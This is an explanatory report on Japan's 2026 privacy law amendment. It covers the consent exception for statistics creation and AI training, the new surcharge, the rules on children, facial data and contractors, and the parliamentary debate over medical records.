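On 22 January 2025 the PPC adopted the new reasoning. It suggested that the need for consent should depend partly on whether a use directly affects the individual's rights, as well as on whether it benefits society. On that basis it listed "AI development that can be classified as the creation of statistics" among the uses that might not need consent.

The PPC's paper of 5 February gave the details, and on 5 March the PPC published its complete views on reform. Companies could share personal data, and could collect sensitive information that was already public, if they used it only to create statistics or similar general results. In return, the PPC expected to require several things of them:

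- The companies supplying, receiving or collecting the data would publish their names and describe the planned analysis.
- A supplier and a recipient would agree in writing that the data was for this purpose alone.
- The company that received or collected the data could not use it for anything else or, in general, pass it on.

The PPC left the exact scope to rules that it would write later. It also recommended collective lawsuits in the March paper.

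Keidanren, the federation of large companies, welcomed the new direction and said the PPC had reopened the general discussion partly at its request. But it also asked for a wider exception with fewer of the safeguards the PPC had offered to justify it. It wanted to drop the condition that results be "general", and to let recipients pass data on to others who accepted the same restrictions. It objected to naming each recipient publicly, since a company testing a secret product idea might have to reveal its partners. It also saw no need for a company to publish anything before collecting sensitive information that was already public. Keidanren thought the surcharge and other enforcement measures needed separate and careful discussion.

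JANE also stressed that data mattered to Japan's competitiveness. It asked the PPC to test the proposal against real examples to make sure it would allow the uses companies hoped for.

By 16 April, eight individual experts and 22 organisations had commented, including the housewives' federation Shufuren, other consumer groups, the bar federation and the Japan Medical Association. The PPC's summary shows how the critics argued but doesn't attribute particular remarks.

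Some critics rejected the premise, insisting that asking for the individual's consent is a basic principle in every situation, and called the exception premature, especially for generative AI. Another critic accepted the premise but doubted the safeguards, arguing that if anybody could receive the data, so could someone who had no intention of keeping the rules. This critic wanted an independent body to certify recipients first. A commenter on medical records asked who would check that the results no longer identified individuals, and warned that patients might stop trusting doctors if clinics handed over named records without asking.

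Another objection was that the PPC applied its own test inconsistently. If consent matters most where data use directly affects people, the PPC should have started with profiling, in which companies analyse data about someone to judge or influence that person. The PPC had cited the spread of profiling as a reason for the review, yet it put profiling off for later study and moved ahead with the cases where it thought people needed less protection. This is a good objection. It suggests that the PPC was applying its new principle mainly where businesses would benefit, though it doesn't prove that the statistics exception was wrong.

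Several commenters would accept the exception only alongside a surcharge to discourage misuse and collective lawsuits to compensate victims. They reasoned that nobody can know in advance whether a recipient will use the data only for statistics, so the law has to make misuse expensive afterwards. One of them described the three measures as inseparable.

### The Cabinet's data policy of June 2025

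The PPC's bill did not reach the Diet in 2025. Meanwhile, the privacy review became part of a larger government project. In December 2024 the government's digital reform council had set up a group to study how medicine, finance, industry and other fields could use more data. The PPC took account of that work and presented its own proposals to the group in April 2025.

On 13 June 2025 the Cabinet adopted the Basic Policy on Data Utilisation Systems. The policy was meant to create what a related economic plan called a virtuous circle between data and AI. The Cabinet aimed to submit a bill for a general law on data use to the next ordinary session of the Diet, and the privacy amendment was to support that law. According to Ochiai, officials had looked at foreign models such as the European Health Data Space, the European Union's system for sharing health records.

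In a regulatory reform plan of the same day, the Cabinet also asked the PPC to reconsider consent requirements for statistics, public health and hospital research, and to send an amendment bill to the Diet as soon as it had reached a conclusion. It wanted the same bill to include penalties and other enforcement measures so that people would trust the system, but without unduly discouraging business activity. Supporters of the surcharge could therefore argue that the Cabinet had tied it to the relaxation of consent, while companies could argue that it had to be mild.

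The Japanese government settled the general privacy law and plans for data use together. One commenter had warned against this in the spring, arguing that the privacy law should come first and that plans for data use should then fit around it, as they do in the European Union.

In December 2025 the Cabinet repeated the request in its first AI Basic Plan, asking the PPC to work on consent rules that would make AI development easier. The plan directly links the AI Promotion Act to the privacy reform, but the PPC had proposed the exception almost a year earlier, so the plan only added political support.

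### The reform policy of 9 January 2026

The PPC's reform policy of 9 January 2026 formed the basis of the bill. The PPC kept the statistics exception, which covers AI development, and its conditions. It added that its rules would limit the exception to uses unlikely to harm people's rights. It also proposed new protection for children under 16 and for data extracted from people's faces.

The surcharge survived in a narrow form. The PPC would be able to impose one for four types of conduct:

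- supplying personal information to someone who seems likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it on that person's behalf
- obtaining personal information by deception or other improper means and then using it
- giving personal data to a third party without the necessary consent
- misusing data obtained under the statistics exception

PPC slides from later that month illustrate the last of these with a company that collects sensitive information from websites for statistics and then uses it to target advertisements. A surcharge would apply only if the case involved more than 1,000 people and harm to their rights, and a business that had taken reasonable care would be exempt. The list did not include poor security, so a company would pay no surcharge for losing even a million records to hackers.

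The amount would equal what the business had gained from the violation, which would remove the profit without adding a punishment. A business that expected to be caught half the time would still expect to profit on average, unless it also feared criminal penalties or damage to its reputation.

The PPC dropped collective lawsuits from the reform. It said that the groups involved did not yet cooperate enough, and that officials still had to work out how a law protecting individuals' rights would fit with the consumer lawsuit system. Individuals would have to rely on the PPC or sue on their own.

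| Stage | Consent | Surcharge | Collective lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim summary, June 2024 | Exceptions based on public benefit | Under discussion | Under discussion |
| Expert report, December 2024 | Outside the panel's task | Possible design, with arguments on both sides | Arguments on both sides |
| Views paper, March 2025 | No consent for statistics and some AI development | Still disputed | Recommended |
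| Reform policy, January 2026 | Exception kept, within limits set by PPC rules | Proposed for a few serious violations | Postponed |

The companies got most of what they wanted on consent, although Keidanren failed to have the publication duties removed. The surcharge that critics won was weak, and they did not get the provision for lawsuits that some of them had considered essential to the bargain.

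How far the PPC had reversed itself since 2023 is debatable. The legal starting point had changed. In 2023 OpenAI needed the neighbour's consent to collect the forum post about the neighbour's criminal record. Under the January 2026 policy, a developer that met the conditions could collect it without consent, and the policy contained no general requirement to delete such information before building a dataset. But the law firm Miyake sees a consistent line, and it is right that the PPC still worried about sensitive data. In 2023 the PPC wanted OpenAI to remove sensitive information before training, and in 2026 the government told the Diet that it would expect companies to delete details they clearly did not need.

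### The companion bill on government data

On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet approved the privacy bill together with a second bill, which grew out of the June 2025 data policy. The second bill would amend the Digital Administration Act and the Act on the Promotion of Information Processing to give businesses a way to obtain data held by national government bodies.

Under the procedure Ochiai describes, the Prime Minister would issue guidelines on priority fields and data safety. A company would then submit a business plan to the responsible minister, who could certify it after hearing from the PPC on whether it complied with the APPI. Once certified, the company could request the government data specified in the bill. For example, a company that wanted to predict floods might apply to combine a ministry's river measurements with its own weather model. Foreign companies could also apply if they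 could comply with Japanese law.

Hospital and patient records would stay under the APPI and a separate law on medical data, and the bill would give companies no new right to them. The state would examine each company before releasing government data to it. A company using the statistics exception would need no certificate, even to receive medical histories from another business, although critics had wanted this kind of advance check for everyone's data.

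A committee of the House of Representatives approved both bills on 21 May 2026, and both were still before the House of Councillors on 7 July, according to Miyake. The Diet passed the privacy amendment on 10 July. It is unclear whether the companion bill also passed.

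## What the 2026 privacy amendment allows and requires

Act No. 56 of 2026, which grew out of the PPC's January policy, waives the consent requirement for "statistics creation", including some AI development. It also introduces the surcharge and adds rules on children, facial recognition and contractors. The PPC is still writing the rules that will determine the exception's scope.

### What counts as statistics creation

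Article 2(13) of the amended APPI defines statistics creation. The law firm Miyake, in its commentary on the promulgated Act, divides the definition into five requirements:

1. The business starts with a large volume of information.
2. It extracts information about the elements of this material, and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses it.
3. The result describes trends or characteristics of the material as a whole.
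4. The result is not information about an individual.
5. The PPC's rules recognise the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

A retailer that sorts 100,000 people's purchases by age and region can meet these requirements. A lender that judges one customer's creditworthiness cannot, even if it calls the work "statistics" or "AI training", because the result concerns that customer.

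The fifth requirement gives the PPC a great deal of power, since an activity that meets the other four qualifies only if the PPC's rules cover it. The lawyer Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, describes the reform as targeted. It changes particular consent rules but does not give businesses a new general ground for using personal data of the kind European law provides.

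### How the definition compares with the copyright exception

The first two requirements closely resemble the definition of data analysis in Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which also covers extracting, comparing and classifying elements of a large body of material. Both laws are based on the assumption that such analysis does little harm. That assumption was the reason for making the copyright exception so broad, while the privacy law includes low risk in the definition itself and has the regulator decide which activities meet it.

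| | Data analysis (Copyright Act) | Statistics creation (APPI) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Many works, or a large volume of other information | A large volume of information |
| Result | The definition sets no limit | General trends or characteristics, and nothing about an individual |
| Safeguard against harm | A proviso that courts apply to each case | PPC rules that say in advance which activities qualify |
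| Duty to publish | None | The business must describe the analysis publicly |
| Sharing the data | With anyone who will use them only for analysis | With a named recipient, under a written agreement |

The most important difference from the Copyright Act is that the privacy amendment limits the results. Suppose a company uses a computer to compare 10,000 job applicants' essays and rank the applicants. Copying the essays could count as data analysis under the Copyright Act, because the computer extracts and compares their elements and nobody reads them for enjoyment. But the ranking does not count as statistics creation under the amendment, because it contains information about each applicant.

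Since 2019, copyright law has let developers post collections of copyright works online for others to train on. The privacy exception would not let them do the same with medical histories, because a supplier can transfer data only to recipients it has named and made an agreement with. The exception is therefore more useful to companies that already know each other than to researchers who publish open datasets.

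Neither law lets people opt out. According to Watanabe (2026), in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* ("The APPI as Amended in 2026"), a minister told the Diet that people cannot demand that the supplier stop using their information just because they have found a company's published notice. Publishing the notice mainly helps people discover misuse.

### Which AI development qualifies

The amendment does not regulate generative AI by name, as Miyake observed of the bill. But the government told the Diet that statistics creation includes AI development, and A&O Shearman interprets the term as covering the use of data to train AI. Tanaka and Wachi, in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, say more cautiously that it includes "certain AI developments". Miyake assesses four types of project:

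| Project | Miyake's assessment |
|---|---|
| Training a model to learn general patterns from a large body of data | Can qualify |
| Estimating each person's health risks and showing them the result | Needs careful examination |
| Scoring individual job applicants | Outside the exception in principle |
| Inferring a person's politics, medical history or creditworthiness | Outside the exception, or high-risk |

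The law may treat stages of the same product differently. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, teaches the model general patterns of language and can qualify. Fine-tuning the model on particular people's preferences and past behaviour might not qualify, and neither might looking up someone's records and putting them into a prompt to get an answer about that person.

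Scoring can be harder to classify than Miyake's table suggests. Suppose a bank receives other companies' customer records under the exception. If it uses them to give each of those customers a credit score, it clearly breaks the rule. But it might instead use the records to learn that people with irregular incomes miss more payments, build a general model, and later apply it to its own loan applicants. The training would produce only a general pattern, and the bank would score applicants using their own data.

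Miyake judges each stage and its output separately, so the training could fall within the exception, although the firm places AI that scores job applicants outside it. When Diet members asked how the law would treat the use of AI results in hiring and lending, the government pointed to the general ban on improper use and to laws against discrimination in particular fields. This answer suggests that the exception restricts a business's use of the exempt records more strictly than its later use of the model.

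### What remains undecided for generative models

If a chatbot can state that a named private citizen has diabetes, its training has arguably produced more than general trends. According to Miyake, the government's position is that businesses must process the data until nothing in the result corresponds to a particular individual, and it considers the risk of re-identification very low after that. But it also accepted that there is no general technique for proving that a model has completely lost the personal information it learned.

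The government therefore accepted that a developer does not automatically violate the exception if it has taken the necessary and reasonable technical measures but some link to an individual survives. A link might survive because someone has a rare combination of characteristics, or because an attacker can work out whether a person's record was in the training data.

This is practical, but it makes the legality of training depend on which measures count as reasonable, and the PPC has yet to specify them. Miyake expects developers to combine several measures. They could delete names before sharing the data, mathematically limit how much any single record can influence the model, filter the model's output, and try to make it "unlearn" particular facts afterwards. Requiring all of these could exclude smaller developers, but accepting an output filter alone would leave the information in the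 model.

The answer matters even more for a developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download. If the weights still contain personal data, releasing them could breach the exception's limits on passing data on, and users could remove any filter.

### The two routes and their conditions

Article 30-2(1) lets a business collect sensitive information without consent if the information is currently public. Article 30-2(5) lets a business give personal data to a third party without consent. This data does not have to be public, so it can include hospital records. Article 31-3 extends the permission to transfer data to cookie identifiers, browsing histories and similar data, which do not identify anyone by themselves but may do so once the recipient combines them with its own records.

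The conditions build on those that the PPC proposed in 2025. According to Miyake, they are as follows:

- **Publication.** A business that collects public information must first publish its name and a description of the analysis. For a transfer, the published details must name both the supplier and the recipient. The business that holds the data must keep the notice available for as long as it handles them, and it must normally announce any substantial change beforehand.
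- **Written agreement.** For a transfer, the two sides must record, on paper or electronically, that they are relying on Article 30-2(5).
- **Need.** The recipient must need the data for statistics creation. The Act does not require suppliers to remove names in every case, because the government thought this would be too burdensome for hospitals and others with large amounts of free text. But the government told the Diet that it would be illegal to supply names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete.
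- **No other use.** Statistics creation must be the only purpose, except that a business may also collect public information in order to supply it to others for statistics creation. The use must match the published description. An employee who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity would break this rule.
- **Limits on onward transfer.** A recipient cannot use the exception to give the data to a third company, and in general cannot pass them on at all.

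A company that makes datasets could therefore scrape public information and supply it to an AI developer, but the developer could not pass it to a partner. Recipients abroad must maintain safeguards that meet the APPI's standards. The supplier must make sure these safeguards continue and publish information about them. The APPI's ordinary security duties also apply to the data.

These conditions are fairly strict on paper, but the Act does not include the advance check on recipients that one critic wanted in 2025.

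### Example: scraping public posts about illness

Suppose a developer wants to train its chatbot on how people describe symptoms, and plans to scrape two million public posts. Many posts describe the writer's own illness, and existing law already lets the developer collect those without consent. Others mention a colleague's depression or an uncle's cancer, and the developer would normally need that person's consent to collect the information. A crawler cannot reliably tell the two kinds apart.

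Under the new exception, it does not have to. The developer publishes its name and plan, scrapes the posts, trains the model, and updates the notice if the plan changes. The exception covers only posts that were public when the developer collected them, so it excludes messages copied from a closed support group, even if the same facts also appear on a public page.

The developer would break the rule if it used the posts to compile a list of people with diabetes and sold the list to a food supplement company, or if it built a service that answered questions about named people's health, because both would produce information about individuals.

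Watanabe thinks developers should still follow the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI about sensitive information. This would be prudent, but the legal basis for requiring it is uncertain because the warning rested on a consent rule that will no longer apply to developers who meet the new conditions. The PPC has also not yet said which of the warning's four demands it will keep.

Copyright may also protect the posts. Article 30-4 would allow the developer to copy them as long as it had no enjoyment purpose. The developer therefore needs an exception under each law, and only the privacy law requires it to tell the public.

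### Example: pooling two companies' customer records

Suppose a pharmacy chain and a supermarket chain want to train a model that predicts demand for cold medicine. Many of the pharmacy's records are sensitive because they contain prescriptions. At present, the pharmacy would need its customers' consent before giving the records to the supermarket.

The companies could hire an analysis firm as a contractor, because the APPI does not treat a contractor as a third party. This works when the firm analyses each client's data separately. But in Miyake's view, a contractor's role does not include combining several clients' records and analysing them together. Demand for such analysis is growing, and Miyake says companies in many industries now use services that combine data from several businesses, for purposes such as market research and producing AI training data.

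The new exception also lets the pharmacy give the supermarket the records that the project needs, once the two chains have published their names and a description of the project and signed an agreement. The supermarket may then train a model that learns, for example, that sales of ginger tea rise two days before sales of cold medicine. It may share that finding freely because it concerns no individual. It may not send vouchers to customers whose records mention heart medication, or pass the records to an advertising agency.

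It is harder to say whether the supermarket may match the two sets of records person by person, for instance by telephone number, to see what the same customers buy in both shops. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the PPC's secretariat justifies the exception partly by businesses' growing wish to pool data and analyse it across sources. The government also told the Diet that even raw data with names and device identifiers can qualify for the exception if the final result has no link to individuals. But Miyake warns that it will remain hard to justify matching one person's records across services or against a company's own database.

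The definition regulates the result more clearly than the steps that lead to it, so temporary matching should be allowed in principle. Companies will still want the PPC to confirm this before they invest. If the PPC forbids matching, the supermarket could compare only totals, such as weekly sales by district, and the pharmacy could usually supply those without relying on an exception.

When only one company's data are involved, hiring a contractor will often remain simpler. The client must supervise the contractor but need not publish anything. Under the exception, the supplier has no duty to supervise, but both sides must publish information and make an agreement.

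### Other new exceptions to consent

The Act adds or widens three other exceptions, which matter less for AI:

- A business may share information where this is clearly consistent with what the person wants. A hotel booking site can give the guest's details to the hotel, and a bank can send a recipient's details to a bank abroad. Watanabe says that the bank could not rely on this exception to train AI on the payment records, because customers do not expect such use.
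- The APPI already allowed uses without consent to protect life or property, public health or children's welfare, but only when consent was difficult to get. In future, other reasonable grounds for not asking will also suffice. Banks could find it easier to exchange information about fraud, for example.
- The exception for academic research will expressly include hospitals and clinics. Miyake notes that a company cannot use it for product development by calling the work research, though a company in a genuine joint study may benefit.

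### The surcharge

Until now the PPC has had no power to fine anyone directly. A company faced criminal penalties for most breaches only if it disobeyed a PPC order. Under the new Article 148-3, the PPC can impose a surcharge if five conditions are all met, according to A&O Shearman:

- The conduct is one of the four types of violation that the PPC proposed in January 2026, which include breaking the rules of the statistics exception.
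- The company received money or something else of value for the conduct, or for stopping it.
- It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The violation affects more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge corresponds to what the company received, and a Cabinet Order will set the exact calculation method. If a broker obtained 5,000 people's medical records under the statistics exception and sold them to an insurer for ¥3 million, the surcharge would be about ¥3 million. If the records concerned only 900 people, the broker would face no surcharge, although the PPC could order it to stop. Miyake adds that the surcharge is higher for companies that have paid one before and lower for those that report their own violations.

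The payment condition may make the surcharge hard to apply to AI developers. A developer that receives records for a medical study and uses them to improve its general chatbot has misused them, but nobody has paid it to do so. The PPC might argue that part of the chatbot's subscription income counts. It would then have to work out how much of that income came from the misuse, and Miyake expects this kind of calculation to be difficult.

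Companies that supply data can also face a surcharge. A member of the Diet asked what would happen if a recipient promised to use records only for AI development within the exception and then profiled individuals. The government replied that a supplier that had taken proper care would probably escape the surcharge, but one that had simply believed the recipient's promise might not. Suppliers therefore have a reason to investigate recipients and write audit rights into their contracts. This partly makes up for the lack of an official check in advance, at least where the supplier is paid.

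### Orders and criminal penalties

The PPC will also be able to order a company to notify people affected by a violation, and it will be able to ask hosting and cloud companies to help stop violations. The maximum penalty for individuals who improperly supply or steal personal data will double, from one year in prison or a fine of ¥500,000 to two years or ¥1 million. These offences previously applied only to people seeking improper gain, but they will also cover people who intend harm, such as an employee who leaks records out of revenge. A new offence will cover people who obtain personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control of it, if they seek improper gain or intend harm.

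### Contractors that train on their clients' data

Under the existing law, the client is mainly responsible for making sure that a contractor uses data only for the work it was hired to do. The new Article 30-3 imposes this duty directly on the contractor. For instance, a call-centre company that records conversations for a client may not use the recordings to train a speech model that it sells to others. Miyake warns that a contract term allowing use "to improve the service" will not necessarily make such training lawful.

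Article 58-2 exempts contractors that only follow detailed instructions, such as for data entry, printing or scanning, from some of the APPI's rules. A company that provides a chatbot and uses its customers' conversations to improve the model is unlikely to qualify, because it decides for itself how to use the conversations. The Act has no transitional provision for existing contracts, so companies with long-term cloud and outsourcing agreements may need to renegotiate them before the rule takes effect.

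The Act is stricter than before for some AI companies, including contractors. A contractor that wants to use its clients' data for its own models will need another legal basis, such as the statistics exception, which would require it to publish what it is doing.

### Children under 16

The APPI previously had no provisions specifically about children. Under the amended law, when a business needs consent from a child under 16 or has to notify them, it must in principle go to the child's legal representative instead, usually a parent. A business that handles children's information must give priority to their best interests. Children can also ask a business to stop using or sharing their data, and they don't have to show that it broke the law. The business can refuse in some circumstances, such as when stopping would seriously disrupt its operations.

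According to Miyake, the government chose 16 partly because witnesses in Japanese civil courts can take an oath from that age, and partly because European law uses it as an upper limit. The Act does not say how businesses should check ages. Watanabe expects a tick box to be enough for some low-risk services, but not when the company knows, or could easily find out, that a user is under 16.

These rules require a parent's consent only where the law already requires consent. A developer that relies on the statistics exception therefore appears not to need a parent's consent to collect a public post about a child's illness, but it would still have to consider the child's best interests.

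### Facial recognition data and contact lists

The Act creates a special category for data that identify people by physical features that others can easily capture without their noticing. The main example is facial feature data, which software extracts from the eyes, nose and mouth to recognise a person. The category excludes ordinary photographs and systems that count crowds without identifying anyone. Photographs of people that a developer uses to train an image generator would therefore normally remain under the general rules.

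A shop that uses facial recognition must tell people who operates it, why, what features it records and how to make a request about their data. In Miyake's view, a sign with only the words "facial recognition in use" will not be enough. Businesses may not sell facial data through the opt-out procedure. People can generally demand that a shop stop using their data even if it has done nothing wrong, but members of the Diet pointed out that the shop may have to scan the person's face to find the right record. The government said shops could do this temporarily to delete the data.

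The Act also bans obtaining contact details by deception or using them in ways that could encourage unlawful conduct, even when the details do not identify anyone by themselves. The ban covers addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and some online identifiers. Businesses that sell personal data through the opt-out procedure must check who the buyer is and why it wants the data, and a buyer that lies can be fined up to ¥100,000. These rules mainly target the trade in lists of names, which criminals use to find victims.

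### The draft rules of October 2026

On 26 August 2026 the PPC set out what the lower-level rules would cover. MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026) reports that a Cabinet Order will govern how surcharges are calculated, while the PPC's rules will set the conditions for the statistics exception and the details companies must publish. The PPC planned to consult groups representing individuals and businesses before asking the public to comment on a draft.

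On 1 October the PPC's secretariat presented a 53-page draft paper on the statistics exception, contractors, and the reporting of data leaks. Rijo describes it as the second in a series. The paper phrases each proposal as a question to the commission and gives no date for the rules to take effect.

The secretariat proposes that companies publish the details of each exempt transfer on a single web page that names both parties and that search engines can read. This would be much more useful than a sentence buried in a privacy policy, because journalists and consumer groups could find and compare the pages. It would help individual customers less, because the page would not name the people in the data. A pharmacy's customers, for example, would have to think of searching for the pharmacy. In 2025, Keidanren had opposed naming recipients.

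The secretariat confirms that the collection route includes web scraping and says the transfer route covers personal information that a company has not organised into a database. It would also reduce companies' paperwork for leaks. Companies might be able to submit batched reports of leaks that affect only one person, which make up 84% of reports. When a leak poses little risk to the people affected, the Act itself lets companies take other measures instead of notifying them.

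The secretariat left the guidelines, and the rules on improper use and enforcement, for later meetings. The PPC planned to hear from outside groups on three topics until mid-October and to begin formal hearings late that month, according to MLex's *Japan's DPA to broaden consultations on amended privacy-law rules* (2026). The participants include Consumer Rights Japan, the Japan Youth Council and MyDataJapan.

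### When the Act takes effect

The Act takes effect in stages. A few preparatory provisions took effect on promulgation, 17 July 2026. The heavier criminal penalties, the new offence of improper acquisition and the fine for buyers who lie take effect on 17 January 2027.

The main provisions start on a date that the Cabinet will choose. They include the statistics exception, the surcharge, and the rules on children, facial data and contractors. A&O Shearman puts the latest possible start date at 17 July 2028, while Miyake puts it at 16 July because it counts the day of promulgation as the first day of the two-year period. The surcharge will not apply to anything a company did before the surcharge takes effect.

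Until then, the existing consent rules apply. In December 2026, for example, a developer that scrapes posts about other people's illnesses cannot rely on the new exception, even if it publishes everything the Act will require.

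## The parliamentary debate on the privacy amendment, April to July 2026

When the Cabinet approved the privacy bill in April 2026, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto said that letting developers use sensitive data without consent was important for building AI models in Japan. Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines* reports that he also called the bill balanced because it added fines and new protection for children's and facial data. Several opposition parties objected, mainly over medical records. They failed to change the text, but their questions led to admissions and promises that matter for the rules the PPC is now writing.

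On 5 June, with the bill halfway through the Diet, Matsumoto told reporters that Japan had to press ahead or become an "AI colony", and that it "can't afford to fall behind", according to The Standard's *Japan could end up an AI colony if it falls behind*.

The argument seems to be that requiring consent keeps useful data from Japanese developers, so the country will come to depend on foreign models. But foreign companies can use the statistics exception too, if they can comply with Japanese law. The exception will favour Japanese developers only if they rely more on Japanese data than their rivals do. That is plausible for hospital software but much less so for a general chatbot.

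### From Cabinet approval to passage

On 7 April 2026, the Cabinet approved a personal data bill for submission to the Diet, as MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) noted that day. Some foreign reports in April said that Japan had already changed its law, but the Diet took another three months to pass the bill.

The most important exchange came on 12 May, when members of a House of Representatives committee asked whether companies could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without the patients' consent. The government said they could, according to Miyake's newsletters summarising the debate. The committee heard outside witnesses on 14 May and voted a week later. A House of Councillors committee began its questions on 17 June and heard witnesses on 19 June.

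| Date | Vote | Parties reported in favour | Parties reported against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | House of Representatives committee | Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| 26 May | Full House of Representatives | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
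| 8 July | House of Councillors committee | LDP, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Okinawa Whirlwind |
| 10 July | Full House of Councillors | LDP-led coalition, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party |

The positions in the two full houses come from Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* and *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, lists the July committee vote. Lower-house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed the Centrist Reform Alliance earlier that year, so much of the opposition in both houses came from the same camp.

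Before the vote on 8 July, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Okinawa Whirlwind proposed removing sensitive information from the statistics exception. Two supermarkets could still have pooled their customers' purchase data without consent, but a hospital would still have needed its patients' consent to share their records. The committee rejected the amendment, which would have left much of the reform intact but removed the part that Matsumoto considered important for Japanese models.

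The two sides were closer than they appeared from the votes. The Centrist Reform Alliance opposed the bill but joined four other parties in proposing the supplementary resolution that the House of Representatives committee attached to it. The Alliance also supported the companion bill on government data, while Sanseito opposed both bills. The House of Councillors passed the companion bill on 10 July as well. It will let certified companies use government data such as maps, for example to develop self-driving vehicles.

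### Named medical records without consent

Critics' main objection was that a hospital could send a company a file of names, addresses and diagnoses without the patients' permission. The government conceded this and added that public bodies could receive such files too. It defended the exception by pointing to its limit on results, which rules out scoring patients or advertising to them.

This addresses the fear that a company might use the results against people, but it does not help a patient who told a psychiatrist about an old addiction and simply does not want a software company to have the record.

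Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the House of Councillors, argued that the right to control information about oneself follows from the constitutional right to privacy, so the authorities cannot waive consent as they please. If that right were absolute, it would also rule out exceptions that the APPI has long contained, such as those for public health. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that commercial AI development is a weaker reason than public health for overriding someone's wishes. The government's answer to that claim depends on the harm being very small.

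A briefing of 13 June from 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), the office of the opposition member Ryo Koriyama, described the APPI's history as one of growing protection. It warned that the bill could shift the law towards letting data move without the individual's involvement. The 2015 amendment complicates this account, because it had already created a category of anonymised data that companies may share without consent. But that rule requires a company to remove people's identities before sharing the data, while the 2026 exception lets the recipient receive identifiable records and produce something anonymous from them later.

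### Removing names before transfer

A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked the government to make hospitals delete names and addresses before sending medical histories. Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, replied that this was easy in a table with a column for names but too burdensome in free text.

He relied instead on the Act's "need" condition, under which hospitals must leave out names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete. He gave the example of images that show how pancreatic cancer develops. A developer has no use for the patients' names, so the hospital should remove them first.

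The test works well for the images but less well for a discharge letter, which may name the patient, a daughter and two doctors in sentences about symptoms. The developer doesn't need those names either, but a hospital might say they are hard to delete. Software that finds names in text will make this excuse less convincing over time. The government promised details in guidelines and said the PPC's rules would require recipients to take steps to delete items they do not need.

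### Looser rules than the special medical data law

Japan's Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act already governs the use of medical records for research and development. Only certified businesses may handle these records, and patients can refuse to have theirs included. A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance called the bill a "reversal" because it would let uncertified companies obtain similar records for AI development under the general privacy law, making that law less strict than the one written specially for medical data.

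The government replied that the two laws had different purposes. The APPI covers every field, and the exception permits only the creation of statistics. It said that requiring certificates would create a barrier to entry and defeat the aim of encouraging data use.

This explains why the government wanted an easier route, but it also supports much of the criticism. A company that only wants to train a model will have little reason to seek certification. The special law will remain useful for supplying processed medical data to other researchers, because recipients under the statistics exception generally cannot pass records on.

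### Doctors' duty of confidentiality

Under the Penal Code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secrets without good reason commits a crime. The health ministry's parliamentary secretary told the Diet that using the statistics exception would not automatically excuse a doctor from this duty of confidentiality. A disclosure is lawful if it was reasonable in all the circumstances, and following the exception's conditions counts in the doctor's favour.

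This answer may limit the sharing of hospital records more than the Act's own conditions do. A hospital's lawyers cannot assure its managers that a transfer is lawful just because both sides have published a notice and signed an agreement, so they will probably advise waiting for official guidance. The maker of a health app usually owes no such professional duty, so its users' records may reach AI developers sooner than hospital files, although the Diet spent far more time on hospitals.

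### A surcharge that critics called too small and too narrow

Opposition members in both houses complained that the surcharge was low and covered too few violations. The government answered that it had to make a "small start" because Japan's privacy law had never included a surcharge. It promised to examine the amounts and conditions at the next three-yearly review.

The Communists objected most strongly to the exemption for poor security, because weak security causes many of the most serious leaks. Digital Watch reports that the drafters had removed fines for such leaks. The government said that covering all security failures would be too harsh, because they range from deliberate misconduct to simple carelessness, and that it would be difficult to calculate how much money a company had saved by neglecting security.

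Neither reason is very persuasive. The surcharge already exempts companies that took reasonable care, and the Diet could have limited it further to gross neglect. The surcharge is hard to calculate because the government chose to base it on the company's gain. European regulators can fine a company without working out what it saved, because European law caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover.

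Daimon blamed the narrow scope on opposition from Keidanren and other business groups. Jiji Press also attributes the restriction to cases involving more than 1,000 people to business concerns that broader penalties would discourage lawful data use.

In a 28 May interview published by BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga also regretted the limited surcharge and the absence of collective lawsuits. But Uga thought the bill's best feature was that it made it easier for the PPC to issue orders. Previously the PPC could normally issue an order only if a company had ignored a formal recommendation without good reason and serious harm was imminent. In 20 years it had issued only one emergency order, which needs no prior recommendation. The amendment lowers the threshold for both types of order.

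Uga wanted to abolish the recommendation stage because information that has spread online is hard to remove. He also wanted to let the PPC issue orders to companies that host an offender's data, where the Act only lets it make requests. The debate over the surcharge somewhat overshadowed these proposals, even though a quick order can stop a violation while a surcharge only takes away the proceeds afterwards.

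### Foreign companies and data leaving Japan

Matsumoto warned that Japan would become an AI colony if the bill did not pass. Some members feared that the bill itself would make Japan a "digital colony". Members of the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito, among others, asked whether companies linked to foreign intelligence services could obtain Japanese data and whether Japan needed a law to register foreign agents.

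The government replied that the exception would not relax the APPI's rules on sending data abroad. The government said it would enforce the security duties, cooperate with foreign authorities, and withhold government data where disclosure would harm the public interest. It did not plan to refuse access to companies from countries that deny similar access to Japanese companies.

Officials can deliver a surcharge order to a company abroad through a consulate, and can seize its assets in Japan. But the government admitted that collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no assets there.

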